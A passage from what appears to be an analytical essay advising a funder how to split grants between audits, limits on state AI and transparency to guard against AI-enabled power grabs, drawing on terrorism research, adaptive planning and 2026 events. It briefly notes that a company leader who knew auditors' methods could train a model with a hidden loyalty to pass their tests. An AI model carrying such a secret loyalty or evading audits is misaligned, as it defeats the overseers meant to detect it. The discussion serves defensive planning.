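Terrorism provides some evidence on whether people switch. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon did the same. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) studied quarterly figures for different types of attack from 1968 to 1988. It found that after the detectors went in, there were 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but almost 12 more hostage incidents away from aircraft and 7 more assassinations (figures from Sandler, 2003, *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*).

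Something similar happened when the United States fortified its embassies in 1976. Attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the secured compounds increased. Sandler considers these substitutes more harmful to society than the attacks that the barriers prevented. The funder's points don't account for the possibility that a substitute is worse than what it replaces, because they count a successful company grab and a successful government grab as equally bad.

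Safeguards against one kind of attack sometimes reduce other kinds too, instead of shifting attackers towards them. Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats, so some kinds of attack increase and decrease together.

The evidence on this important question is thin. In *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found seven moderately rigorous evaluations. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises their results from five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8, with no statistically significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they probably overlap too much to count as separate confirmations.

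This evidence gives the funder reason to doubt a safeguard that blocks one route and ignores the rest, but it can't be used to estimate how often coup plotters would switch routes. Terrorist groups can try many attacks and learn from each, and a group that can hijack an aircraft can also take hostages in a building. But someone plotting to seize a state may get only one attempt.

Two of Sandler's practical lessons probably carry over. One is that cutting terrorists' resources should reduce every kind of attack, because they then have less to spend on any kind. For AI, the closest equivalent is to restrict something every plotter needs, such as the secret use of large amounts of compute. Transparency partly achieves this.

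The other lesson is that attackers invent ways past barriers that stay the same. Hijackers replaced metal guns with plastic ones, and hand grenades with bottles of flammable liquid. Similarly, a company leader who knew how auditors search for secret loyalties could train a model to pass their tests. The 10 points for audits against a company power grab would then shrink over time unless part of the grant paid for new audit methods.

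### Who could really switch

Plotters against a state have less freedom to change their plans than hijackers do. An executive coup relies on a sitting leader's legitimacy, and a military coup usually relies on senior officers' authority over their troops, as Davidson explained on the AXRP podcast. A company leader has neither and cannot get either by changing plans.

If audits made it too risky to plant secret loyalties, such a leader could still offer a head of government exclusive use of the company's best models in return for a share of power. The funder would classify that as a government power grab. Heads of government have much less reason to make the opposite switch, so most switching would probably be from the company route to the government route.

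Suppose half of all would-be plotters are company leaders, half are heads of government, and only some of the company leaders can find a willing politician to work with when audits block them. If none can, audits alone give an average of 6.5 points of protection. Each company leader who switches faces 3 points of protection instead of 10, so the average falls to 5.8 if 20 percent can switch. Above that share, the 53/47 split is better than audits alone, so the case for it does not depend on plotters being completely free to change their plans.

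Concentrating on limits on state AI is less dangerous when switching is one-way. Company leaders would face only 1 point of protection, but heads of government could not avoid the 9 points on their own route by switching. If a government grab is more likely than a company grab by 5 to 3, as the first adviser believes, the limits alone would average 6.0 points, slightly better than the split.

Switching plans can also take years. Hugo Chávez led a failed military coup in Venezuela in 1992, went to prison, and won the presidential election in 1998. A safeguard that forces such a delay is useful even if the plotter eventually finds another way to take power.

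Nobody plots slow erosion, so nobody will steer events towards it because the funder left it unguarded. The funder therefore has to rely on a probability for this scenario, in which the 53/47 split earns about 1.9 points and transparency earns 4. If the funder uses worst-case reasoning for the two grabs and a probability for slow erosion, the split stays ahead of transparency as long as that probability is below about 28 percent, and both advisers put it at 20 percent.

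Companies may still react to safeguards against slow erosion, for example by moving work to subsidiaries that a disclosure law does not cover. They would be doing this to protect their profits rather than to seize power, so it would lower a safeguard's score in the slow erosion column without making a power grab more likely.

### Publicity and the scramble for power

The funder's work could also affect people who had no plans to seize power. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity about AI-enabled power concentration could give power-seekers ideas and provoke opposition to safeguards from those who stand to gain from concentrated power. It could also start a scramble in which people try to seize power because they believe others are about to.

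Rivals may scramble for power even if each would rather live in a free country than rule it. For illustration, suppose each of two rivals values a world in which neither seizes power at 10, seizing it unopposed at 8, a struggle in which both try at 4, and losing to the other at 0. If *r* is the chance that the rival will try, holding back is worth 10(1 − *r*) and trying is worth 8(1 − *r*) + 4*r*. Trying is the better choice once *r* passes one third. A campaign that raised each side's estimate of *r* from 20 to 40 percent could therefore start a struggle that neither wanted. Reliable evidence that a rival is not plotting would lower that estimate and make a struggle less likely. The payoff table omits this benefit of transparency.

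Expectations also matter during a coup. Davidson described to AXRP the argument in Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* that soldiers want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. If this is right, publicising safeguards that would make a coup fail could help, because soldiers and officials would be slower to believe such an announcement. Publicly claiming that AI has made coups easy might have the opposite effect.

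Safeguards can also change when people act. Sandler recounts that after the United States bombed Libya in 1986, terrorists brought forward planned attacks, and terrorism rose for a few months before returning to its old level. Their motive was protest, but a deadline might also lead a plotter to act sooner. If a law banning a president from commanding military robots alone were due to take effect in two years, the president would know how long the opportunity would last. Advocates could ask for interim limits that start immediately.

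80,000 Hours suggests three precautions. People should work on something else if they lack good judgement about these risks and have no access to someone who has it. Those who do the work should use less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". They should also favour work that a power-seeker would find hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency measures, over detailed accounts of how a takeover could happen.

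The last precaution conflicts with stress-testing, since the funder needs somebody to describe how each grant could fail. The funder also cannot ask legislators to guard against a danger that nobody is allowed to describe. It could reasonably publish the general routes to power concentration, which are already widely known, and withhold details that would help someone act, such as which audit an AI system with a particular loyalty would pass or which official could disable a safeguard alone. The funder can share those details with the people able to fix the weakness, and write this arrangement into the grant before the research starts.

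## Staging the grants and watching for signposts

So far the funder has committed all 10 million dollars at once. It could instead spend part of the money now and decide on the rest as it learns which scenario is unfolding. Such a plan can be robust because the funder can change it, even if no fixed version would do well in every scenario.

### Plans that expect to change

Haasnoot and colleagues gave flood planners a method for this in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners set a long-term aim, commit to a few short-term actions and agree on a framework for choosing later ones. They treat every measure as temporary. A sea wall, for example, works until the water rises past a certain height, called its tipping point. Planners draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, with tipping points as the stations where they must change lines. They avoid early choices that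 would close off good options later.

Transparency scored 3 against a government grab in the stress test, and that is its tipping point. The funder should therefore watch how much of the government's AI use is secret, and have another grant ready.

Since 2012, the Environment Agency has used an adaptive plan to protect London and the Thames Estuary from tidal floods. *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) gives some of the plan's thresholds, such as an average of 50 closures of the Thames Barrier a year. Engineers must finish each improvement before the estuary reaches its threshold, so the agency works backwards from that date. It wants a replacement or upgrade for the barrier in operation by 2070, so it must choose one by 2040.

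The Environment Agency checks indicators such as sea level and the condition of the defences every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the substantial changes made in the first full review. The agency moved the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. It also raised the planning time for defences downstream from 5 years to between 10 and 15. It had originally favoured two options for the barrier, but it kept all the options open after finding that their costs and benefits were now closer together.

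All three date changes mean that work has to start earlier than the agency first thought. A funder could easily make the same mistake by underestimating how long it takes to pass a law or train auditors. Because AI changes faster than the sea, the funder would also have to check its indicators far more often, perhaps every three months.

### Will there be a warning?

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army at the end of the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and ask which could fail within the planning period. For each vulnerable assumption, *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) recommends signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. A shaping action is meant to control whether the assumption fails, and a hedging action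 prepares for its failure.

A grant for audits, for example, rests on the assumption that companies will let auditors in. A company's refusal to renew an auditor's access would be a signpost. The funder could press for a legal right of access (a shaping action) and pay for research on audits that need less access (a hedging action).

Dewar and colleagues illustrate the method with Shell's decision about whether to build a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field. The platform made sense only if gas prices stayed high, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35 percent of its gas and oil from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners thought a political opening in Moscow could end the agreement, and they identified people who might lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell also hedged in advance by cutting the platform's costs and declining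 to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. The story comes from a book on strategic planning by Peter Schwartz, and one success is weak evidence of how often the method works. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing in the short term can prove a planning method effective.

Good signposts can be hard to define. In an exercise about the Army's distant future, planners imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman, but they could find no single event that would show it happening, so they could only weigh instances for and against. Slow erosion poses the same problem. With the two kinds of grab, the problem is that plotters may hide or fake the signs. The funder should rely more on signs that are hard to fake, such as a dismissal or a signed contract, than on official assurances.

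It is safe to delay an action if a warning will leave enough time to act or, when there will be no warning, if the action can be completed quickly enough after the assumption has failed. For secret loyalties, the funder may get no warning, and audit methods take years to develop, so audits need money early. A president's attempt to rule by decree would be easier to see, but a law on military AI would take too long to pass once the attempt had begun. A legal fund for challenging unlawful orders can pay lawyers within weeks, so most of its money can wait.

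### What waiting is worth

The running example can put a figure on the benefit of waiting. Under the first adviser's beliefs (30 percent for a company grab, 50 for a government grab and 20 for slow erosion), the best single grant is limits on state AI, which averages 5.4 points. Now suppose the funder could wait until it knew the true scenario. It would choose audits for 10 points, limits for 9 or transparency for 4, and would average

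0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.3

However, delay also reduces the grant's effect. If it removes a share *d* of that effect, waiting is better when 8.3 × (1 − *d*) > 5.4, that is, when *d* is below about 35 percent.

No real signpost will be this reliable. Suppose the signal names the true scenario 70 percent of the time and each of the wrong ones 15 percent of the time. It names a company grab correctly with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It also does so by mistake, with probability 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 when a government grab is coming and 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 when the truth is slow erosion. Audits are the best response to this signal, and they contribute 0.21 × 10 + 0.075 × 3 + 0.03 × 1 = 2.355 points to the average. The same steps for the other two signals give:

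| Scenario the signal names | Chance of this signal | Best grant | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company grab | 31.5% | Company audits | 2.355 |
| Government grab | 42.5% | Limits on state AI | 3.285 |
| Slow erosion | 26.0% | Transparency | 1.160 |

The contributions add up to 6.8 points, so the funder can tolerate a loss of (6.8 − 5.4)/6.8, or about 21 percent. If a grant loses a tenth of its remaining effect with each year of delay, the funder can wait two years for this signal but not three. If it loses a fifth each year, the funder can wait only one year.

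The tolerable loss falls quickly as the signal gets worse. A signal that is right half the time raises the average only to 5.9, which justifies a loss of about 8 percent. The tolerable loss also differs between advisers. The second adviser, who already expects 6.1 points from audits, would accept a loss of 28 percent for perfect knowledge but only 11 percent for the 70 percent signal.

The same arithmetic limits how much to spend on monitoring. If monitoring could produce the 70 percent signal without delay, the funder could spend up to 21 percent of its budget on it, or $2.1 million, and still come out ahead by the first adviser's figures. This limit is generous, because nobody has shown that monitoring can be that accurate. Longview Philanthropy treats monitoring as a priority, partly because it expects important developments to be secret or hard to pick out from noise. It wants monitors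 to follow pressure and agreements between governments and AI companies, official uses of AI, and changes in company policies.

### The cost of delay

A loss of 21 percent is small. Longview thinks hard-to-reverse steps towards concentrated power could plausibly come within five years. If so, waiting two years could use up much of that time. The groups that make a safeguard work also take time to build. A legislative committee that has never overseen military AI needs staff with security clearances and some experience of asking the right questions, which it cannot get at short notice even with more money.

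Laws may also be easier to pass while nobody knows whom they will restrain. A party that might lose the next election has a reason to limit whoever wins it. A leader who already has an obedient AI workforce has a strong reason to block those limits and more power to do so.

The most serious problem is that a sign may come too late to act on. Suppose a company leader's plot gives no sign until it has succeeded, but the funder recognises the other two scenarios perfectly and in time. Money held in reserve then scores nothing against a company grab, so waiting averages 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.3 points. That is less than the 5.4 from paying for limits immediately, even if delay does no other harm.

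These costs differ between grants, so the funder can make some grants now and delay others. It can fund transparency now, which helps in all three domestic scenarios and makes the signposts easier to see. It can also pay specialist teams to prepare by developing audit methods or drafting laws, and hold back money for work that can expand quickly.

### A list of signposts

The list below separates early signs, which call for preparation and closer monitoring, from strong signs, which release reserve money. The thresholds are illustrative.

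| Scenario | Early signs | Strong signs | Money goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company grab | A company keeps its best model for its own use for six months, or ends an outside auditor's access | Auditors or a whistleblower find a planted loyalty in a deployed model, or a chief executive removes the staff who could block changes to one | Emergency audits, legal help for whistleblowers |
| Government grab | Officials get exclusive use of a leading model, or exempt their AI logs from public-records law | The government defies a final court ruling on its use of AI, or puts autonomous weapons under one person's command | Lawsuits, support for legislators and inspectors |
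| Slow erosion | Two companies supply most of the AI that drafts laws and advises officials | Over several years, legislatures repeatedly drop popular limits on those companies after the companies object | Disclosure, citizens' AI tools, work on economic policy |
| Autocracy overtakes | An autocracy's best model comes within three months of the democracies' best | It leads on independent tests for two quarters in a row | Security against theft, research on compute in democracies |

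Among the strong signs in the table, those for slow erosion are the weakest. A legislature can drop a popular law for many ordinary reasons, and by the time the pattern is clear, the companies may be too influential to challenge. The funder should therefore rely less on waiting for signs in this scenario than in a government power grab.

### The events of 2026

Several events of 2026 resemble early signs. The funder should judge each event by dividing its probability if one scenario is coming by its probability if the others are. If the ratio is 1, the event is no evidence about which scenario is coming, however alarming it looks. The 70 percent signal has a ratio of 0.7/0.15, or about 4.7.

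In April, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Exclusive access to such a model could help a company leader seize power, so the restricted release is slight evidence of such a plan. But a careful company with no such plan would also have restricted the model. Anthropic announced the restriction publicly, shared the model with outsiders and launched one of the same class for general use on 9 June.

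The government then gained more control over access. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government see their models early. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes that the final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30. The temporary export controls on Anthropic's models followed later that month. In August the White House decided to keep its framework for reviewing models secret, and Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) calls its reasons unclear. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 advocacy groups warned that the process gives the government priority access and the power to deny the public access. They also feared that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would entrench those companies.

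A dispute over military use supports the same conclusion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic refused to relax contract terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. An appeals court upheld the label in September by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the president and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks.

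A leader planning to escape legal control would want to remove contract terms like these, but so would an ordinary defence department, since the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The courts were also still acting as a check on the government. In August a district judge, Rita Lin, ruled against it in a related case and found that it had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that this ruling remained in effect. The funder should watch whether the government obeys such rulings, because that would be more informative than the dispute itself.

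On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an agreement that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee to study the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that these steps are voluntary, though the text leaves room to make them law later. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company. Görgen also describes plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for their own standards body.

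The accord fits every domestic scenario, so it should hardly change anyone's probabilities. An adviser worried about company leaders can point out that the audits go to the companies' own boards, while one worried about the president can point to how closely the president works with those leaders. Companies largely policing themselves fits slow erosion a little better, but external audits could also make it harder for a company to seize power.

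New state laws are evidence that correction still works. California's SB 53 has required published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar reporting duties from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). These laws make a power grab by a company slightly less likely relative to one by a government, since state laws do little to restrain a president.

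The ratios below are illustrative. The government's moves share a row because they involve the same administration and mostly the same company, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence.

| Event | Company grab | Government grab | Slow erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Early access, secret framework, export controls and Pentagon label | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
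| White House accord | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| State laws | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The funder multiplies each adviser's probabilities by these ratios and rescales the results to total 100 percent. The first adviser moves from 30/50/20 to about 25/56/19, and the second from 50/30/20 to about 45/35/20. The first would still fund limits on state AI, and the second would still fund audits. It would take nine independent events with a ratio of 1.2, all favouring the same scenario, to match the 70 percent signal.

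None of the events is a strong sign, so none should release reserve money for a particular scenario. The secret framework is still a reason to lower transparency's payoff score against a government power grab, perhaps from 5 to 4, which remains above the tipping point of 3. The Illinois law makes audit grants more useful, because companies will need competent auditors by 2028.

### Grant terms that keep options open

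The funder could, for example, spend $6 million now and hold $4 million in reserve. If it divides the $6 million in the proportions that minimise regret under diminishing returns, audits get about $2.7 million, limits on state AI $1.7 million and transparency $1.6 million. Part of the transparency money would pay for watching the signposts. If returns are proportional to spending, the 21 percent threshold applies equally to each million in the reserve. Diminishing returns strengthen the case for giving every team some money now.

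Longview's terms suit a staged plan. Its first grants typically last 6 to 18 months, and it will consider larger renewals once a project shows signs of success. It looks for work that produces something useful within months and expects many grantees to change direction as they learn.

A grant's renewal should depend on the quality of the team's work as well as on whether its scenario looks more likely. An audit team that has found better ways to detect hidden loyalties may deserve more money even if the latest news is about the president. A team that produced nothing should not be renewed just because its subject is in the headlines.

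Short grants make hiring harder, because people are reluctant to leave a secure job for one that may end in six months. They also leave an organisation less time for its work, because it is always applying for money. The funder can reduce both problems by deciding on renewals at least three months before the money runs out, and by promising a final grant to any team it drops. Work that takes years, such as building a legal team, needs a longer commitment with agreed points at which either side can end it.

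Trustees should also write rules for the reserve that state the signposts, how much money to release and who will judge whether a signpost has been reached. The judges should not work for a grantee, because a team that gets more money after signs of a government power grab has a reason to see them. A few trustees should be able to release a limited sum, say $500,000, within days. The funder should keep the reserve in cash or short-term bonds, not AI shares. It could hold some of the money abroad in case a hostile government freezes its accounts.

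The reserve also needs an end date, or the trustees may keep waiting for a clearer sign. If a year's delay reduces the money's effect by a tenth, the date should be no more than two years away. If no strong sign has appeared by then, the funder should spend the reserve according to its beliefs at the time.

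## When to bet on one scenario

If the trustees mostly expect one scenario when the reserve reaches its end date, spreading the money may seem too cautious. There are four main arguments for a concentrated bet. The funder may be confident enough to justify one, and grants of half the size may achieve nothing. Extra work may also change the result far more in one scenario than in the others, and philanthropists may be better placed than anyone else to take risks.

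### How confident the funder has to be

Let *g* be the probability of a government grab. Both advisers give slow erosion 20 percent, which leaves 0.8 − *g* for a company grab. Each option's expected value is then a straight line:

- Company audits: 10(0.8 − *g*) + 3*g* + 0.2 = 8.2 − 7*g*
- Limits on state AI: 1(0.8 − *g*) + 9*g* + 0.6 = 1.4 + 8*g*
- Transparency: 5(0.8 − *g*) + 5*g* + 0.8 = 4.8

The lines for audits and limits cross where 8.2 − 7*g* = 1.4 + 8*g*, so *g* is 6.8/15, or about 45 percent. Audits are best below that value and limits are best above it. Both average about 5.0 there, so transparency never has the highest average.

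| Probability of a government grab | Company audits | Limits on state AI | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.2 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 30% (second adviser) | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 45% | 5.05 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 50% (first adviser) | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 |

A bet does not require a precise forecast. If the trustees' estimates ran from 55 to 75 percent, limits on state AI would lead by at least a point throughout that range. But the two advisers' estimates fall on either side of the crossing point, with the first only 5 percentage points above it, so the choice depends on which estimate is used.

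Some wrong choices lose more points than others. Transparency trails the best option by at most 3.4 points, when a government grab is impossible. Limits on state AI would trail by 6.8 points in that case. At the other end of the range, audits would trail by 5.2 points and transparency by 3.0.

The crossing point also depends on the scores. An adviser could reasonably give audits 7 points against a company grab instead of 10. Transparency would then have the highest average for *g* between 25 and 42.5 percent, and the second adviser would switch to it. So trustees who want to bet need to be confident about how well the safeguards work as well as who is dangerous.

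### When half the money buys nothing

The square-root curve used to split the budget assumes that the first dollars do the most good. In a campaign for a law, later dollars may do more. The campaign needs lawyers to draft the text, experts to testify and staff who stay until the vote. If the money runs out a month before the vote, the campaign may achieve nothing.

Suppose audits and limits on state AI each have no effect with less than $7 million and their full effect with $7 million. Transparency has no minimum, and the effects of different grants add up.

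| Allocation | Company grab | Government grab | Slow erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million for audits | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| $5 million each for audits and limits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $6 million for audits, $4 million for limits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $7 million for audits, $3 million for transparency | 11.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The 60/40 split now earns no points, although it looked safe when half the money bought half the points. But in every scenario, the allocation in the last row scores higher than spending everything on audits. A minimum sum is a reason to fund one project in full, and the funder can still hedge with the remaining money.

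The funder also has to know roughly what the minimum is. The forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns in its title against relying on a single guess like this. If the minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $10 million, each extra million raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Half the money then buys half the expected payoff, so the case against splitting no longer holds. Before betting for this reason, the funder should ask people who have passed similar laws what they spent.

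Thresholds may matter less for a whole field than for one project. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that many problems have roughly logarithmic returns, so each doubling of effort adds about the same amount of progress. Its evidence includes mathematics, where mathematicians proved a fairly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while their number grew exponentially. But mathematicians can pick the easiest of thousands of conjectures, while a funder that wants one particular law on military AI cannot replace it with an easier one.

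### Where extra work changes the result

The most likely scenario is not always the best one to bet on. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note about when advanced AI will arrive, distinguishes a scenario's probability from its leverage, which is the expected impact of the work if that scenario happens.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* gives an example. Someone is campaigning for a bill in a city council and thinks it has about an even chance of passing. In one version, the members are undecided and will listen to their constituents. In the other, most members will follow the mayor, who has already decided, but the campaigner doesn't know which way. The odds are the same in both, but campaigning is much more likely to change the result in the first.

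Leverage has two parts. Stakes are how much harm follows if the scenario ends in lasting control, and tractability is how far the grant lowers the chance of that ending. The value of a bet within its own scenario is

probability × stakes × tractability

The payoff table treats the stakes as equal. To separate the parts, suppose the stakes are 10 in every scenario and one point in the table stands for a tenth of a percentage point off the chance of lasting control. The first adviser's figures are then:

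| Scenario | Best grant | Probability | Stakes | Tractability (percentage points) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company grab | Company audits | 0.3 | 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Government grab | Limits on state AI | 0.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Slow erosion | Transparency | 0.2 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Now suppose a president's allies control both chambers of the legislature and would block most limits on state AI, lowering the grant's tractability to 0.5. The product for a government grab drops to 2.5, below that for a company grab, even though a government grab is still more likely. Stakes can also change the order. A trustee who thought slow erosion six times as harmful as either grab, because nobody would ever try to reverse it, would give it a product of 4.8 and rank it first.

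A high product does not settle which grant to make, because a grant may also help in other scenarios. With the weaker limits, the first adviser's full averages are 4.7 for audits, 3.4 for limits and 4.8 for transparency. After accounting for leverage, this adviser no longer bets on a government grab, but chooses transparency, a cross-cutting measure, over a bet on companies.

Leverage is also easy to overestimate, because supporters of a scenario tend to think of reasons their work would matter there. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of Forethought's note, finds that the usual case for concentrating on very short timelines omits major considerations against it. The funder is especially likely to make this mistake because so few people have tried any of these safeguards.

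Neglect is somewhat firmer evidence for betting on a scenario. *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* discusses the economist Robin Hanson, whom some people criticise for studying a future in which computers run copies of human brains when ordinary AI seems likelier. Hanson answers that perhaps 100 times as many people work on ordinary AI, which is probably not 100 times as likely. If it were 10 times as likely, each person studying brain copies would cover 10 times as much probability as each person working on ordinary AI. Betting on a less likely power grab could make sense for the same reason, if almost nobody else was working on it.

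### Betting on hits

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for risky philanthropy in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In what he calls hits-based giving, a funder accepts that most of its grants will fail because a few enormous successes can make up for the failures. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky was willing to support work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the possible success was large enough.

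The essay's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farm productivity in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. Another is crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, which one book says Katharine McCormick funded alone. Philanthropists can take such risks because they don't need to make a profit or justify their work to a wide public, as companies and governments do.

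If larger foundations already pay for audits, limits on state AI and transparency, a small funder can put all its money into a long shot. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of being worth 60 points against either kind of grab, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its average is 0.8 × 0.1 × 60 = 4.8 points, the same as transparency's. If success were worth 70 points, the average would be 5.6, and the first adviser would prefer the project to limits on state AI.

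However, the funder should check that others are covering the rest of the portfolio. One project with a 10 percent chance of success will probably fail, while ten independent ones have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. A funder with $10 million could fund ten such projects only at $1 million each, which may be too little for any of them.

It is also unclear how often the approach works. Karnofsky acknowledges that famous successes may give a biased picture, though he adds that his examples come from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to count the successes among Open Philanthropy's grants and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. A few historical examples show that large hits are possible, but a funder can't use them to estimate whether its own long shot has a 10 percent or a 1 percent chance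 of success.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

When a bet goes to the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is probably too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if the estimates are unbiased. Some are too high and some too low by chance, and choosing the highest tends to select an option whose value was overestimated.

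*Optimizer's curse*, a forum reference entry, quotes an illustration in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a person who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten options the average would be about 1.54, so the expected disappointment grows as the list of proposals gets longer.

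Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they explained that a simulation error had made the disappointment look too small. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. The person still picks the best option 73 percent of the time, so the curse is mainly a reason to expect less from the chosen option.

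It can also change which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler address the problem with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as does a statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In simple cases, this means pulling each estimate towards the typical value for its group, and pulling less reliable estimates further.

Suppose grants of this kind typically average 3 points. The funder might trust 80 percent of the gap between transparency's score and 3, because governments have long experience of disclosure rules in other industries. It might trust only half of the gap for audits and limits on state AI. The first adviser's averages would then become:

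- Company audits: 3 + 0.5 × (4.7 − 3) = 3.85
- Limits on state AI: 3 + 0.5 × (5.4 − 3) = 4.2
- Transparency: 3 + 0.8 × (4.8 − 3) = 4.44

After the correction, transparency ranks above the limits. If all three estimates were equally reliable, the correction would shrink the gaps between them but not change their order. The optimizer's curse counts against a bet only when the estimates for it are less reliable than those for the alternatives. That seems likely for a long shot, which almost by definition has little evidence behind it.

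### Funders who share a mistake

A funder betting on one scenario can't count on others to cover the rest if everyone relies on the same forecast. Suppose five funders each have a 30 percent chance of backing the wrong scenario. If they judge independently, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. If all five copy one estimate, the chance is 30 percent.

Work on power concentration is especially prone to crowding around the same scenarios because the field is small. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million. Hanson has noticed that people who think about the future tend to focus on a few popular scenarios, and a single widely read estimate could have the same effect on funders.

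Karnofsky accepts some of this risk in his essay. He argues that refusing to take advice from friends and like-minded people could rule out some of the best grants. He also recommends precautions, such as disclosing personal connections, looking hard for the best counter-arguments and consulting staff who have no such ties. A funder could also have its advisers write down their own probabilities before they read anyone else's.

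### Losses that nobody can undo

A philanthropist who funds safeguards against the wrong kind of power grab may not get another chance, because whoever seizes power could entrench themselves permanently. A venture capitalist, by contrast, can still profit from a tenth company after the first nine fail.

Every option in the table is meant to prevent the same kind of permanent loss, so irreversibility alone does not favour a hedge. An option that prevents more of that loss on average is still better. Irreversibility matters more for a plan to make one bet after another, because by Longview Philanthropy's estimate there may be only five years in which to act. If each year's project has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the funder has only a 41 percent chance of at least one success in that time.

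The grant itself might also do permanent damage. Karnofsky recommends considering both the best and worst plausible cases, and using the worst to decide how cautious to be. The worst plausible result of a failed audit project is mostly wasted money and false confidence. A successful campaign for state supervision could give a future president powers that nobody can take back, so funding one requires a much stronger argument.

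### Are robust measures mediocre?

Some critics think hedging leads to dull grants. Karnofsky argues that a compromise among many people with different views may well be reasonable but is unlikely to have an extraordinary payoff. He recommends leaving decisions to the few people who know a subject best. The least contentious package in the Colorado River study had the same weakness as such compromises.

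The criticism is strongest if a plot fails only when protection reaches a high level, say 8 points. Transparency offers 5 points against either grab, and the 60/40 split offers 6.4 against one and 5.4 against the other, so neither option would stop either grab. Audits alone would stop a company grab, and limits alone would stop a government grab. By the first adviser's figures, a bet on limits therefore has a 50 percent chance of working, while the cautious options have none.

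If 5 points were enough, the result would reverse, because transparency and the split would each stop both kinds of power grab, while each specialised grant would stop only one. Nobody knows what level is enough, so the critics have shown only how caution could fail.

Their complaint also applies better to cross-cutting measures than to hedged portfolios, which can consist entirely of ambitious, specialised projects, each run by someone who strongly believes in it. The funder needs a committee only to decide how much each project gets.

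### Not knowing what helps at all

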